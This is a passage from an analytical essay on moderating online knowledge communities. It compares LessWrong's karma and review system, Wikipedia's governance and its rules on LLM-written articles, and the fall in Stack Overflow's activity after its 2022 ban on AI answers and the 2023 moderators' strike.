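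The voters are also largely the people whose votes shaped the original scores. In the 2024 review 363 users voted, and LessWrong multiplied each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, so the same inequality applied again. A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* worried that only very active users have read enough to spend all their points, which gives them still more influence. The weighting may matter less than it seems, because when the organisers of the second review compared users with more than 1,000 karma with the other voters, they found no major differences in either the top ten or the top 40 to 50 posts. Both groups may have judged well, or remembered the posts that were popular at the time.

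An EA Forum user roughly checked how well early karma predicts later judgement, using the forum's Decade Review, a vote on its most valuable older writing. The correlation was 0.47, so karma accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. More than half of the posts in the review were not among the 371 with the most karma. Some of this difference must be because older posts had fewer readers to vote for them, but it still suggests that a second vote adds information.

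Technical alignment work is hard to review this way because many LessWrong voters can't assess it. One said that they often couldn't cast an informed vote on posts about AI. *Review AI Alignment posts* was an attempt to improve this, and included a separate count of Alignment Forum voters' preferences and a request for ideas on how to review the field's work properly. For technical work, the written reviews may be more useful than the ranking, because a review that explains which assumption failed helps the next researcher even if only a few people vote on the post.

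### Putting karma at stake

The yearly review comes far too late to help with machine-written studies that arrive daily. Ebenezer Dukakis proposes that authors give up karma or risk losing a credit for trustworthy LLM use. The proposal is meant to work before anyone has read the post. Authors already risk a little, because downvotes reduce their karma. A larger stake would aim to deter careless authors more than careful ones, as the effort of producing a post used to.

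Suppose an author gains g karma if readers find the post worthwhile and loses s if they don't. An author who cares only about karma, and who thinks the chance of success is p, should post only if

p > s / (g + s).

With a likely gain of 30 and a stake of 60, the author needs to be at least two-thirds confident. That would deter someone who cared about their karma and had pasted in a study without reading it, but not the newcomers who spend months on an experiment with a chatbot and sincerely believe in the result. Established users can be overconfident too, as LessWrong's moderators have complained.

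Losing a fixed stake also hurts some people much more than others. A user who falls from 10,500 karma to 10,440 keeps a 9-point strong vote, while one who falls from 150 to 90 goes from a 3-point strong vote to a 2-point one and drops below the 100 karma that Dukakis suggested for opening a credit account. Newcomers have no karma to stake. If the site gave every new account one free credit, it might have to consider many of the studies it now rejects, and anyone who used up their credit could open another account.

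Somebody also has to decide when an author has lost the stake. If voters decide, the result will depend partly on them following each other, and they have already been too generous to some machine-written posts. Moderators could decide instead, but they would have to read the studies, and the stake was supposed to spare them that work.

The idea would work best for experimental posts with a result that others can check. The author would state what they had verified, and would lose the stake if a reader ran the code and found the statement untrue. Authors should not lose the stake for an honest mistake or a failed experiment, because otherwise they would stop publishing failures, and the field needs those reports. Newcomers could earn their first credit by reproducing someone else's result or finding an error in it. They could do much of that with an AI's help, but a moderator can check a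 specific correction far more quickly than a new theory.

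## Wikipedia: self-government, growth and the loss of newcomers

Wikipedia has always let newcomers begin with small corrections. Anyone can edit most pages without earning points or waiting for a moderator, and anyone else can undo the edit. The English edition has more than 7 million articles, and Citizens and Technology Lab's *Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* (2026) cites an estimate that it is worth roughly $42 billion a year to American users. Volunteers write it and make most of its rules. They faced a rush of newcomers in 2005, 18 years before LessWrong did, and responded with software and more formal rules. In the following years, fewer of the well-meaning newcomers stayed.

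### Ostrom's principles in practice

Wiki software imposes almost no procedure, yet Wikipedia's editors follow hundreds of rules. In 2007 Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Matthew McKeon used four of the eight principles in Ostrom's theory of shared resources to explain why. They studied how editors choose Featured Articles, the ones they consider the encyclopedia's best, and found a formal review process that volunteers had built. For *Decentralization in Wikipedia Governance* (2009), Forte, Larco and Bruckman interviewed 20 people who had held various responsibilities on the English edition, and applied all eight principles. *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (Linåker and Runeson, 2022) compares the two readings, and the table builds on that comparison.

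| Ostrom's principle | Practice on Wikipedia | Difference from a fishery or pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Rules set out who may contribute, which is nearly everyone | Ostrom asked who may take from the resource |
| Rules that fit local conditions | WikiProjects, groups of editors interested in one subject, agree on standards for its articles | Site-wide policies still apply |
| Members can change the rules | Interested editors discuss a change until they reach consensus | Most of the people affected never join the discussion |
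| Monitoring | Any editor can inspect a page's public history and undo a change | Software does much of the watching |
| Graduated penalties | Editors post warnings first, and repeated offences can lead to a ban | A banned user can return under another name |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | The people involved talk it out, and a central body takes the cases they can't settle | Little |
| Right to self-organise | The central community accepts the rules that WikiProjects make | Ostrom meant recognition by governments |
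| Nested layers | WikiProjects work within one language edition, and more than 300 editions share a wider movement | Outsiders may not speak the language of an edition that goes wrong |

Local rules are useful because members of a group like WikiProject Military History, one of the oldest and most productive, can judge better than a general administrator what an article about a battle should contain. Forte and colleagues found that Wikipedia handed more decisions to such groups as it grew, as Ostrom's theory predicts. *Scaling Consensus* (Forte and Bruckman, 2008), an earlier version of the study, reported the same trend in decisions about content and in the regulation of behaviour. LessWrong, by contrast, sends every first post to one small team, whose queue lengthens as the site becomes better known.

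Some of the matches in the table work only because the researchers changed what the principle means. They ask who may add to Wikipedia, whereas Ostrom asked who may take fish or water. They also replace governments with Wikipedia's central community. Both changes are sensible, but principles that can be reinterpreted this easily are hard to refute. Wikipedia was also already a success when the researchers examined it, so finding Ostrom's principles there doesn't show that they caused the success, since a failed encyclopedia might have had most of them too.

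Ostrom's cases had the same limitation, because she deliberately chose commons that had lasted. Community Data Science Collective's *On The Challenges of Governing the Online Commons* points out that these commons also had stable populations. People farmed the same plots year after year and expected their grandchildren to inherit them, so a good reputation was worth protecting. Wikipedia's editors live all over the world, often use pseudonyms and can leave whenever they like.

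The scarce resource on Wikipedia, as on the forums, is volunteers' time rather than text. Linåker and Runeson conclude that a digital commons has to attract contributions without creating more work than its maintainers can manage. Unlike a fishery, which can protect its stock by turning boats away, Wikipedia ends up with fewer maintainers later if it turns newcomers away, even though doing so saves its current maintainers some work in the short term.

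### How Wikipedia lost good newcomers

After Wikipedia's popularity grew rapidly in 2005, its editors wrote software to remove common kinds of vandalism and gave the rules more structure, according to the University of Minnesota's *Wikipedia inadvertently causing its own decline in participation*. Wikipedia usually dealt with growth this way, and *Building governance capability in online social production* (Aaltonen and Lanzara, 2015) describes its governance as routines that developed in response to new problems. But the number of active editors began to fall in 2007 and kept falling for years.

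Some of the new programs undid suspicious edits automatically. Others, such as Huggle, put them in a queue for an experienced editor, who could undo an edit and leave its author a standard warning in moments. If an editor received several warnings, the software could alert an administrator. This is a fast version of Ostrom's graduated penalties, and beginners could receive their first penalty for an honest mistake before anyone had spoken to them.

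Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, examined whether Wikipedia was driving away people it should have kept. They first had to rule out that newcomers had become worse, which would have justified more rejections. They sampled newcomers' first editing sessions from different years, judged each one by hand, and sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people fooling around, people trying to help but failing, and people making useful contributions. They counted the last two groups as desirable. They defined a newcomer as surviving if that person was still editing at least two months later.

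*Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (Governance Across Borders, 2013) reported that the share of desirable newcomers had not changed since 2006. But other editors were undoing more of these newcomers' first edits, often with the new automated tools, and fewer of the newcomers kept editing. Among newcomers of similar quality, those whose edits were undone were less likely to stay. Halfaker and colleagues therefore named restrictive quality control and these tools as causes of the decline.

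The study counts people who tried and failed as desirable, which reveals a loss that the usual way of scoring moderators leaves out. An editor who undoes a clumsy change may be right about the change and still drive away someone who would have improved with practice. If LessWrong's moderators correctly reject a student's weak first post, that doesn't count as a false rejection, but the site may lose the good posts the student would have written later.

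A fall in the share of newcomers who stay also takes years to show. Suppose 1,000 good newcomers arrive every month, a tenth of them become regulars, and 2% of the existing regulars leave each month. The number of regulars settles at 5,000, where the 100 who join each month replace the 100 who leave. If harsher treatment halves the share of newcomers who stay, the number of regulars will eventually fall to 2,500. But after a year it would still be about 4,460, a drop of 11%, and it would take nearly three years to get halfway to the new level. During that time the moderators would see cleaner pages and mostly familiar names, and might well conclude that the stricter policy was working.

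Halfaker and colleagues found that the formal process for changing Wikipedia's rules had also become resistant to changes, especially those from newcomers. Official policies often began as informal essays or proposals by users, a process that *Templates and sovereignty* traces. Most of the norms that dominate the site date from its early years, when it had far fewer editors. Newcomers still had the right to take part in rule-making, as Ostrom's third principle requires, but that right had become much less useful to them.

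### Other explanations for the decline

There is good reason to doubt that English Wikipedia shrank mainly because people were spending their time elsewhere, even though the decline began at about the time Facebook became hugely popular. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports that other wikis rose and declined in a similar way but peaked at later dates. A process inside each community explains peaks in different years more easily than a single outside event does.

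TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) provided the best test of whether Halfaker's explanation applies elsewhere. They repeated what they could of the study on hundreds of wikis at Wikia, a hosting service popular with fans of games and television series. They again found that newcomers whose work others had undone were less likely to stay and that norms became entrenched over time, with effects of similar size.

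The replication does less to rule out a third explanation, that Wikipedia ran short of easy things to write about. Some researchers compared it to an animal population reaching the limits of its habitat, with editors competing for fewer openings. A wiki about a television series runs out of episodes to cover too, so a shortage of topics would also make communities peak at different times. The shortage could explain some of the undone edits, since almost anything a beginner adds to a three-sentence article improves it, but the same addition may make a polished article worse.

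An experiment provides better evidence that the way editors treat newcomers also matters. Morgan (2013), in *Coordinating the Commons*, attributed the loss of core editors partly to an increasingly inhospitable atmosphere and studied a remedy called the Teahouse, where newcomers can ask experienced editors for help. Morgan and Halfaker later ran a controlled experiment that invited some newcomers to the Teahouse but not others like them. The invited newcomers stayed at a higher rate. The invitation didn't affect the supply of new subjects or the appeal of Facebook, so newcomers must have been leaving partly for reasons that Wikipedia could change.

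Harsher treatment therefore probably helped cause the decline, though nobody has established how much it contributed compared with a shortage of easy topics. Alignment research has plenty of open questions, so a lack of things to write about is a less likely explanation if its forums lose newcomers. These forums also have nothing quite like the Teahouse, since LessWrong's guide and standard rejection notices don't give newcomers a person to ask.

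### Who ends up in charge

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that democratic organisations come under the control of a small leadership as they grow. *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tested the idea on hundreds of wikis and found the pattern Michels described, although many admirers of wikis had hoped they would be an exception. As a wiki gained contributors, it became less likely to appoint new administrators, while its existing administrators became more active in writing the community's rules and undid more of other contributors' work.

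Part of this may be harmless. A wiki that already has ten good administrators may not need another, and people who have run a site for years often know best how it works. The danger is that newer members have no way to replace leaders who misuse their position.

That happened on the Croatian Wikipedia. For nearly a decade, a group of far-right nationalists ran the site and rewrote articles to improve the image of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. They banned people who disagreed with them and used fake accounts to make their policies look popular. The Serbian edition used the same software and also attracted nationalists, but no such group took it over. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), Kharazian, Starbird and Hill interviewed 15 people from the two editions and the wider Wikimedia movement to find out why.

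Both sites were tempting targets because they had many readers and mattered to national identity. But on the Croatian edition, it was harder for people outside the founding group to become administrators, formal rules constrained administrators less, and more depended on personal relationships. The comparison covers only two sites and rests largely on people's recollections, so it suggests an explanation but doesn't prove it. Still, it shows that a community's right to govern itself can protect people who have taken it over.

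This is compatible with the finding that formal rules drove good newcomers away from the English Wikipedia. Those rules placed more and more requirements on beginners before their work could survive, while the Serbian Wikipedia's rules limited what administrators could do to everyone else. A forum can require its moderators to give reasons, hear appeals and let new people become moderators without making a first post any harder to write.

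LessWrong meets part of this standard by publishing the posts it rejects. The moderators' role is less open, since a nonprofit employs them. This makes a hostile takeover by users unlikely, but users also can't vote the moderators out.

### Machine-written articles

LLMs have made it easy for newcomers to skip the small corrections and submit a whole article. Volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup have been finding and repairing machine-written passages since late 2023 and have compiled a public guide to the signs of AI writing.

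In August 2025, the English edition's editors agreed that administrators could delete a page immediately, without the usual week or so of discussion, if it was clearly the unreviewed work of an LLM. The signs include sentences addressed to the chatbot's user, references to works that don't exist and nonsensical citations. Any author who had read the page properly would have removed these, so the rule is aimed more at the lack of review than at the use of AI.

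The editors went further in March 2026 and prohibited using LLMs to write or rewrite articles. They made exceptions for basic copy-editing of one's own text and for translation, provided a person checks the result. They also warned against penalising someone for style alone, because some people naturally write rather like a chatbot. LessWrong's software, by contrast, can reject a post because of a score based entirely on its wording.

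Nobody knows exactly how much AI text Wikipedia contains. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used detectors set to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. They flagged just over 5% of new English articles from August 2024. If the detectors caught every AI-written article, the true share would be about 4%, and roughly one in five flagged articles would be a false alarm. If they caught only 70%, the true share would be nearly 6%. These figures cover only one month's new articles, and the models and how people use them have changed since.

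Before Wikipedia had a settled rule on LLM use, Zhou, Cho and Terveen interviewed 16 editors who had used LLMs for their edits (*LLMs in Wikipedia*, 2025). The experienced editors said they checked whether a suggestion made sense and improved the article, verified its facts and sources, and edited the text to fit Wikipedia's style. One checked every word, searched for unfamiliar phrases and asked friends when in doubt. Several toned down praise, because LLM text often includes unsourced claims such as "one of the best". Another regenerated answers and compared several chatbots, which is weaker evidence than looking up a source because models can share the same mistake.

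These editors said that LLMs let them do more. One got help with code for a graph when there was nobody to ask. Another found that an article about a vegetable was missing a whole topic, and checked the facts before adding it. Newcomers valued the help at least as much. One used a chatbot to read up on a subject before paying to travel to a library, and another, a non-native English speaker, used it for proofreading.

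But newcomers often could not tell an LLM's good suggestions from its bad ones. One reread a chatbot's draft several times without knowing which parts Wikipedia would want, and understood only after another editor pointed out the problem. A 20-year Wikipedia veteran thought a new user would "accept, accept, accept" whatever the model proposed. Beginners used to learn Wikipedia's standards by fixing typos and getting feedback on small edits. Zhou and colleagues argue that a beginner with an LLM takes on an experienced editor's job before learning how to do it. They add that many newcomers might have started with a full article anyway, in which case the LLM changed how their first attempt looked more than how they entered the community.

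A user with only about ten edits submitted a draft and was quickly told that the site didn't want LLM material. But when one of the most experienced participants copy-edited a section with ChatGPT, the person who had written it said it was better than anything they had seen before. The difference partly reflects experienced editors' skill in checking. It may also partly reflect concealment, since the section's writer apparently didn't know about ChatGPT. The March 2026 rule would probably forbid that edit, because its exception covers only one's own writing.

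The study can't show how common any of this is. It left out editors who avoid LLMs, and the experienced participants judged the quality of their own work. Yet their accounts match the LessWrong moderators' observation that a model helps most when its user could have spotted the mistakes without it.

### What published sources make possible

Wikipedia's editors have a great advantage over LessWrong's moderators because articles may contain only what reliable published sources support, not editors' own research or arguments. A reviewer can therefore check whether a source exists, is reliable and supports the sentence, without having to decide whether the claim is true. Journals, publishers and newspapers have already done much of that work. If the first reference is invented, the reviewer can often stop there.

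Wikipedia has little need to rely on a contributor's word, because readers can trace a sentence to its source without knowing who wrote it. On LessWrong, a newcomer's theory about how models represent goals may have no published source, and may be worth reading for exactly that reason. Someone has to follow the argument to find out whether it is, and readers often have nobody to question except the author.

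The rule also leads editors to reject some valid contributions. Postrel's *Who Killed Wikipedia* recounts how the novelist Philip Roth tried to correct the site's account of what had inspired one of his novels and was told that it needed secondary sources. Roth then published an open letter in *The New Yorker*, which gave the editors something to cite. An encyclopedia can accept such delays because it aims to summarise what others have already established. An alignment forum with the same rule would miss new ideas until somebody had published them elsewhere.

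Even when an LLM cites a real book, the book may not support the claim, so the reviewer has to find it and read the passage. One editor complained to Zhou and colleagues that an AI search tool kept citing commercial websites that exist only to collect clicks. As more of the web becomes machine-written, editors will have to spend more time deciding which sources to trust.

Forums could still borrow the rule for the parts of a post that describe other people's work. LessWrong could ask first-time authors to link each such claim to the passage that supports it. A moderator could check two or three links in a few minutes. An author would learn far more from a notice that the second link doesn't support the claim than from "Difficult to evaluate".

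## Stack Overflow: strict curation and the arrival of chatbots

Contributions are often even easier to check on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, than on Wikipedia, because a reader who doubts an answer can run the code. The site also had strict rules about what people could ask, and thousands of experienced members to enforce them. Yet the number of questions asked each month fell by about half before ChatGPT came out, and then to nearly zero in the four years after.

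### A library built from questions

On Stack Overflow, one person asks a question, others answer it, and readers vote the best answers to the top. Votes also earn reputation points for the people who wrote the answers. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) describes how users gain powers as they earn points. They can first flag and edit posts, and later join with others to close or delete them. With enough points, they can also see private data about the site's activity. Ordinary members therefore do much of the moderating, but they also elect a few moderators who can act alone.

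Members close questions that are unclear or have been asked before. The site is meant to be a lasting library, and one long-term user told Wu and colleagues that the goal was to help future visitors as well as the person asking. If ten people ask the same question, good answers may end up on ten pages. Closing nine of the questions and linking them to the tenth helps everyone who searches later.

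Jon Skeet, one of the site's best-known contributors, argued in *Stack Overflow Culture* (2018) that someone whose question is closed as a duplicate has learned to search first and to ask more clearly. But that person may see only a refusal and, even if the moderator was polite, think the site is full of "traffic cop" types who enjoy power. Skeet wanted the community to agree on its goal and explain it better to people when they ask a question. A beginner with a broken program usually wants a help desk, and the rules are unwelcoming to anyone who expects one.

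### The decline before ChatGPT

Stack Overflow received 207,169 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 109,120 in November 2022, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), which draws on the site's public database. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so it cannot explain this decline.

Strict closure is the most popular explanation, and the timing fits. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个* (2026), a Chinese report, dates the strict reviewing from 2014 and reports that nearly half of newcomers' questions were closed or marked down. Duplicates probably weren't the main reason for this, since they made up only about 3% of posts, according to an estimate cited in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024). Most of the other closed or marked-down questions presumably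 seemed unclear, off-topic or lazy.

Many regular users blamed the questions. They complained that the site was filling up with poor content from "help vampires", who want others to do their work, and from beginners and people chasing points. In 2016 Ivan Srba and Maria Bieliková tested this complaint, and their analysis supported it. They also found, as Motherboard reported, that the share of active users, who posted an average of one question and one answer a month, had fallen from 15% to 5%. This doesn't prove that active users left, because the share would fall by the same amount if the site tripled its membership by attracting people who only read.

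A third possible cause is that many questions had already been answered. The site has gathered more than 24 million questions, and a programmer who finds an old answer through a search engine has no reason to ask again. Motherboard noted that many people used the site as technical documentation. The founders designed it for that use, so the fall in new questions would partly reflect the site's success.

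Size may also have made the site less efficient. Crowd Dynamics Lab's *The Size Conundrum* (2019) treats question-and-answer sites as markets and describes their output with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard model of production in economics. In its general form,

output = A × x^a × y^b,

where x and y are two inputs, such as the number of questions and the number of people answering. If a and b add up to less than 1, output grows more slowly than the site. With a sum of 0.8, for example, doubling both inputs raises output by only 74%. That could leave more people waiting for a good answer as the site grows, though it doesn't explain directly why they would ask fewer questions.

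Finally, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, around 2020 programmers began joining groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking a question was much more relaxed than on Stack Overflow.

These causes also affect one another. More low-effort questions lead to more closures, which push beginners towards Discord, and as the site accumulates answers, new questions are more likely to look like duplicates. To isolate the effect of strictness, researchers would have to compare newcomers whose questions were equally good but were treated differently, as Halfaker and colleagues did for Wikipedia's newcomers. The decline shows only that closing many questions did not keep the site growing, so we can't tell from it how many good contributors the closures drove away.

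### The fall after November 2022

The second decline was much faster. The table uses KIberblick's counts to calculate the average change per month in each period.

| Period | Questions in first month | Questions in last month | Average monthly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 to November 2022 | 207,169 | 109,120 | −0.6% |
| November 2022 to December 2024 | 109,120 | 17,915 | −7% |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | 17,915 | 4,166 | −11% |
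| December 2025 to September 2026 | 4,166 | 969 | −15% |

If the first decline had continued at the same rate, the site would have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. The counts exclude deleted questions, so they change over time. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives an older count of 25,566 for December 2024. Even a correction as large as the gap between that count and the current one would make little difference to a fall of 99%.

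To measure ChatGPT's early effect, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. The others were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese programming site called Segmentfault, whose users could not officially get ChatGPT. The model was

log(posts on site p in week t) = α_p + λ_t + β × treated + error.

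Here α_p accounts for the usual size of each site and λ_t for anything that affects all the sites in a given week, such as a holiday. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how far Stack Overflow departed from the other sites. The estimate of β was −0.163, an average fall of 15% over six months. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. The sites had moved roughly together before November 2022, which makes another cause less likely. Some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too, so the true effect was probably larger.

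Questions alone fell by less, about 10% on average, so answers fell more than questions. The data were also consistent with almost no change in the number of questions. The shares of posts that readers voted up or down barely changed, so the posts lost to ChatGPT were not only low-quality ones.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They used traffic to other popular websites to predict how many people would have visited Stack Overflow without ChatGPT. Actual traffic was about a million visitors a day, or 12%, below that prediction. They also compared the number of questions on the 50 most popular topics with the same months a year earlier, and found a marked decline. The decline tended to be largest for topics with plenty of public code to train a chatbot on.

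The two studies differ on who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts still asking questions were older on average, and concluded that newer members were leaving. In the other study, posts by people who had never posted before fell by only 8%, compared with about 22% for those with up to 100 earlier posts and 15% for those with more. The definitions may explain part of the difference, because someone who registered in 2015 and asked a first question in 2023 counts as an old account in the first study and a new user in the second.

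### Do social ties protect a community?

Burtch and colleagues also applied their method to programming communities on Reddit and found no decline. They suggest that Reddit's users have stronger social ties, which are harder for a chatbot to replace than answers.

The idea is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it well. Burtch and colleagues relied on earlier research for the claim that Reddit's programmers are more sociable, and did not measure whether people with more ties were more likely to stay. The two sites also differ in what people can post. Stack Overflow's rules favour narrow questions with a definite answer, the kind a chatbot can handle. A chatbot would have a harder time replacing an open-ended discussion of which language to learn, even one among strangers.

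Another explanation is that Reddit is easier to join. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) notes that some people feel ashamed or judged when they post on Stack Overflow, and that many newcomers to AI tools turn to Reddit, where they face fewer barriers. People whose questions have been closed on Stack Overflow are probably also more willing to try a chatbot.

On Stack Overflow, first-time posters declined least. This suggests that social ties were not the main protection against decline, since established members had had the most time to get to know one another. But experienced members wrote many of the answers, so some may have posted less because there were fewer questions to answer.

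*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) provides a further test by comparing 26 Reddit communities where people go for information with 90 hobby communities of similar size over the same months. If chatbots mainly replace the information a community provides, the first group should have shrunk relative to the second. The results rule out a relative decline of more than 3.4%, and AI-written posts had not increased enough to hide a larger one. That the information communities also held up suggests that something about Reddit other than the warmth of its hobby groups protected them. This may be low barriers, open-ended questions, or social ties that form in information communities too.

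The same study repeated its analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found that different kinds of Reddit community were already diverging. Without a comparison group from the same months, such divergence can be mistaken for an effect of AI. This is a reason for caution about the year-on-year comparisons by Burtch and colleagues, but such trends can't explain what has happened to Stack Overflow since.

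This doesn't show that a friendlier atmosphere will keep people posting on alignment forums. These forums may instead be safer than Stack Overflow because they mostly discuss questions without an agreed answer. Their introductory questions are more exposed, since a beginner can now ask a chatbot why people can't just unplug a dangerous machine. That spares regular readers a tired argument, but it also means that the beginner doesn't meet anyone, and that nobody on the forum notices if the beginner later asks a good question.

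### The ban on AI answers

ChatGPT affected the supply of answers even faster than the demand for them. Within days of its release, people were flooding the site with its output, and on 5 December 2022 the moderators announced a temporary ban. The answers took almost no effort to produce and looked convincing, but they were often wrong, as techyes' *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow* (2022) reported. People could check answers by running the code, but setting up and testing each one took far longer than pasting it in.

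Reputation points made the problem worse because they rewarded people for answering, and AI tools could produce plausible answers with little effort. Long-term contributors told Wu and colleagues that many newcomers were submitting barely checked AI answers to earn points quickly.

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), a later study, gives some support to the moderators' concern. It looked at users who had mostly read the site before ChatGPT's release. After the release, their answers became more like a chatbot's, and askers accepted a shrinking share of them as solutions. The study found no evidence that abandoned questions or more competition explained the decline. The answers may have contained more mistakes, or askers may have come to prefer established members.

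Other sites in the Stack Exchange network followed, and by April 2023, 18 of its nearly 180 communities had banned AI content, according to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026). These communities used detectors along with moderators' judgement, and could suspend or permanently ban people who broke the rule.

### The moderators' strike

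On 29 May 2023 the company that owns the network privately told moderators to stop acting against suspected AI content, and the next day it published a policy that differed from the private one. The company argued that moderators' intuition was inadequate and that detectors were demonstrably inaccurate, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). The moderators said the private guidance prevented them from acting in the vast majority of cases, and that AI answers presented as human ones would eventually "drive the value of the sites to zero".

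The company had a reasonable point about penalties. A wrongful suspension can drive a contributor away, so a suspension should require more evidence than a hunch or a detector's score, and the detectors of 2023 were much less tested than the ones LessWrong uses now. The moderators replied that they relied mainly on rules of thumb about quality, not on detectors. The company's case against removing answers was weaker, because a question often has several answers and the site loses little if a moderator mistakenly removes one. The company could have set a high standard of evidence for suspensions and a lower one for removals.

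On 5 June the moderators announced a strike, and many ordinary users joined them. Strikers stopped moderating, and some also stopped asking, answering and voting. A moderator told Wu and colleagues that a small site could survive five days without its moderators, but that Stack Overflow's queues would all fill up immediately.

AI was the immediate cause of the strike, but Wu and colleagues trace the anger back several years. In 2019 the company removed a popular volunteer moderator, known as Monica, without warning or a clear reason, and several others resigned in protest. In 2023 it stopped publishing the regular archive of the site's content, which volunteers regarded as a promise that their work would stay free for everyone. One former moderator doubted that the AI problem would have led to a strike in 2015, when people still trusted the company. Wu and colleagues interviewed only 14 people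 and recruited partly through the moderators' own chat server, so they probably heard more from supporters of the strike than from its critics, though moderators said much the same in public at the time.

The strike lasted about eight weeks. On 2 August the company and the moderators' representatives reached an agreement that let moderators again remove AI-generated posts (*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, 2024). The agreement also gave members a larger part in decisions. One proposal during the strike was to give moderators at least seven business days to comment on any network-wide policy before it took effect. A forum that depends on unpaid expert readers would be wise to consult them before changing what they have to read.

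Some members never regained their trust in the company. They wrote more on their own blogs or moved to Codidact, a similar non-profit site that volunteers had begun building after the 2019 dispute. Most stayed where the readers were. One of those who left told Wu and colleagues, "Communities don't migrate. Communities fragment." More members rebelled in 2024 after the company made a deal with OpenAI, and the company banned users who deleted their answers to keep them out of ChatGPT's training, according to *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*.

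### The company without the questions

The business has moved away from the public site. The investment company Prosus bought Stack Overflow in June 2021 for $1.8 billion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* calls the timing near-perfect for the sellers. Stack Overflow laid off 28% of its staff in October 2023. It now sells Stack Internal, which organises a firm's own knowledge for its employees and AI systems. It also provides public answers to AI developers for training.

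Stack Overflow argued in October 2026 that people who predict the site's death mistake a change in how developers get knowledge for the loss of that knowledge, according to a company statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). In the company's latest survey of developers, 64% said they visited less often for simple questions, but respondents also reported asking harder ones and using the site to check AI answers. That may be true of the people who still visit, but with fewer than 1,000 questions a month, the site is adding very little about new software, and its older answers are going out of date.

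*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, a study from September 2026, still cites the ban on AI answers as policy, and the word "temporary" has gone from the policy's title. The company has also opened a separate service where AI agents may post. Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026) explains that agents can look up solutions there and contribute new ones, which other agents check, and that each agent's standing depends on a person's reputation. This tests an idea that Ebenezer Dukakis raised on LessWrong, that someone should have a reputation to lose when a machine's work turns out to be bad. The approach suits code better than conceptual arguments, because an agent can test whether a fix works.

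### When the people who answer leave

Too many bad posts can ruin a site, and so can a loss of good contributors, but the loss is harder to see. In the earlier example, a forum accepts 18 good posts and 8 bad ones, so 69% are worth reading. If bad submissions multiply, that percentage drops and readers complain. If half of all authors leave, good and bad alike, the forum publishes 9 good posts and 4 bad ones, so the percentage is still 69% and the moderators have less to do.

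In the six months after ChatGPT's release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000, while the votes that posts received hardly changed. Judging the site by average quality would have missed this decline.

The loss can also lead to further losses. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced and expert members cut back on answers more than on questions, and suggest that with fewer developers visiting, people gained less recognition for answering. Slower or weaker answers then give others another reason to use a chatbot. Huxiu adds that highly rated contributors have been leaving faster because AI text makes it harder for readers to recognise professional effort. If so, a flood of AI text can drive contributors away, and stricter screening would help to keep them.

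However, screening can't bring back people who leave for other reasons. The ban removed bad answers from Stack Overflow but didn't give people a new reason to ask questions there. Similarly, alignment researchers might ask a model to criticise their drafts privately instead of posting them on a forum. They may get faster and sometimes better objections, but other researchers won't be able to see those objections or build on them.

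Forums could check for this kind of loss each month by measuring how many experienced members commented on a stranger's post, how long a good first post waited for an informed reply, and how many of last year's regular reviewers had stopped. LessWrong and the EA Forum already have this data. If these measures worsened, forums would need to recruit reviewers or give them more credit. A stricter filter would help only if reviewers were leaving because of what they had to read.

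## Reddit: sudden growth and experiments with rules

Reddit's programming communities stayed busy while Stack Overflow lost most of its activity. They are among the site's more than 300,000 public forums, called subreddits, and volunteers run nearly all of them. The company sets a few rules for everyone, and each subreddit's moderators add their own. One subreddit can delete every joke and another can allow only jokes, even though both use the same software and share many users.

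Reddit has sometimes changed a subreddit's audience overnight. In 2013 and 2014 it automatically subscribed new users to a short list of default subreddits, and its administrators occasionally added to the list. Each addition gave researchers a natural experiment, an event that works somewhat like a controlled trial although nobody planned it as one. When a forum grows by itself, it is hard to tell whether the newcomers changed it or it had already changed in a way that attracted them, but a new default subreddit grew because an administrator had picked it. The experiment is imperfect, since administrators presumably picked healthy forums with broad appeal.

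### Forums that became defaults

Forum operators' standard example of growth harming a community comes from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Each September, new university students annoyed the regulars until they learned the local customs or left. In the early 1990s, America Online gave its customers access too, and newcomers began arriving year-round, which regulars called the Eternal September.

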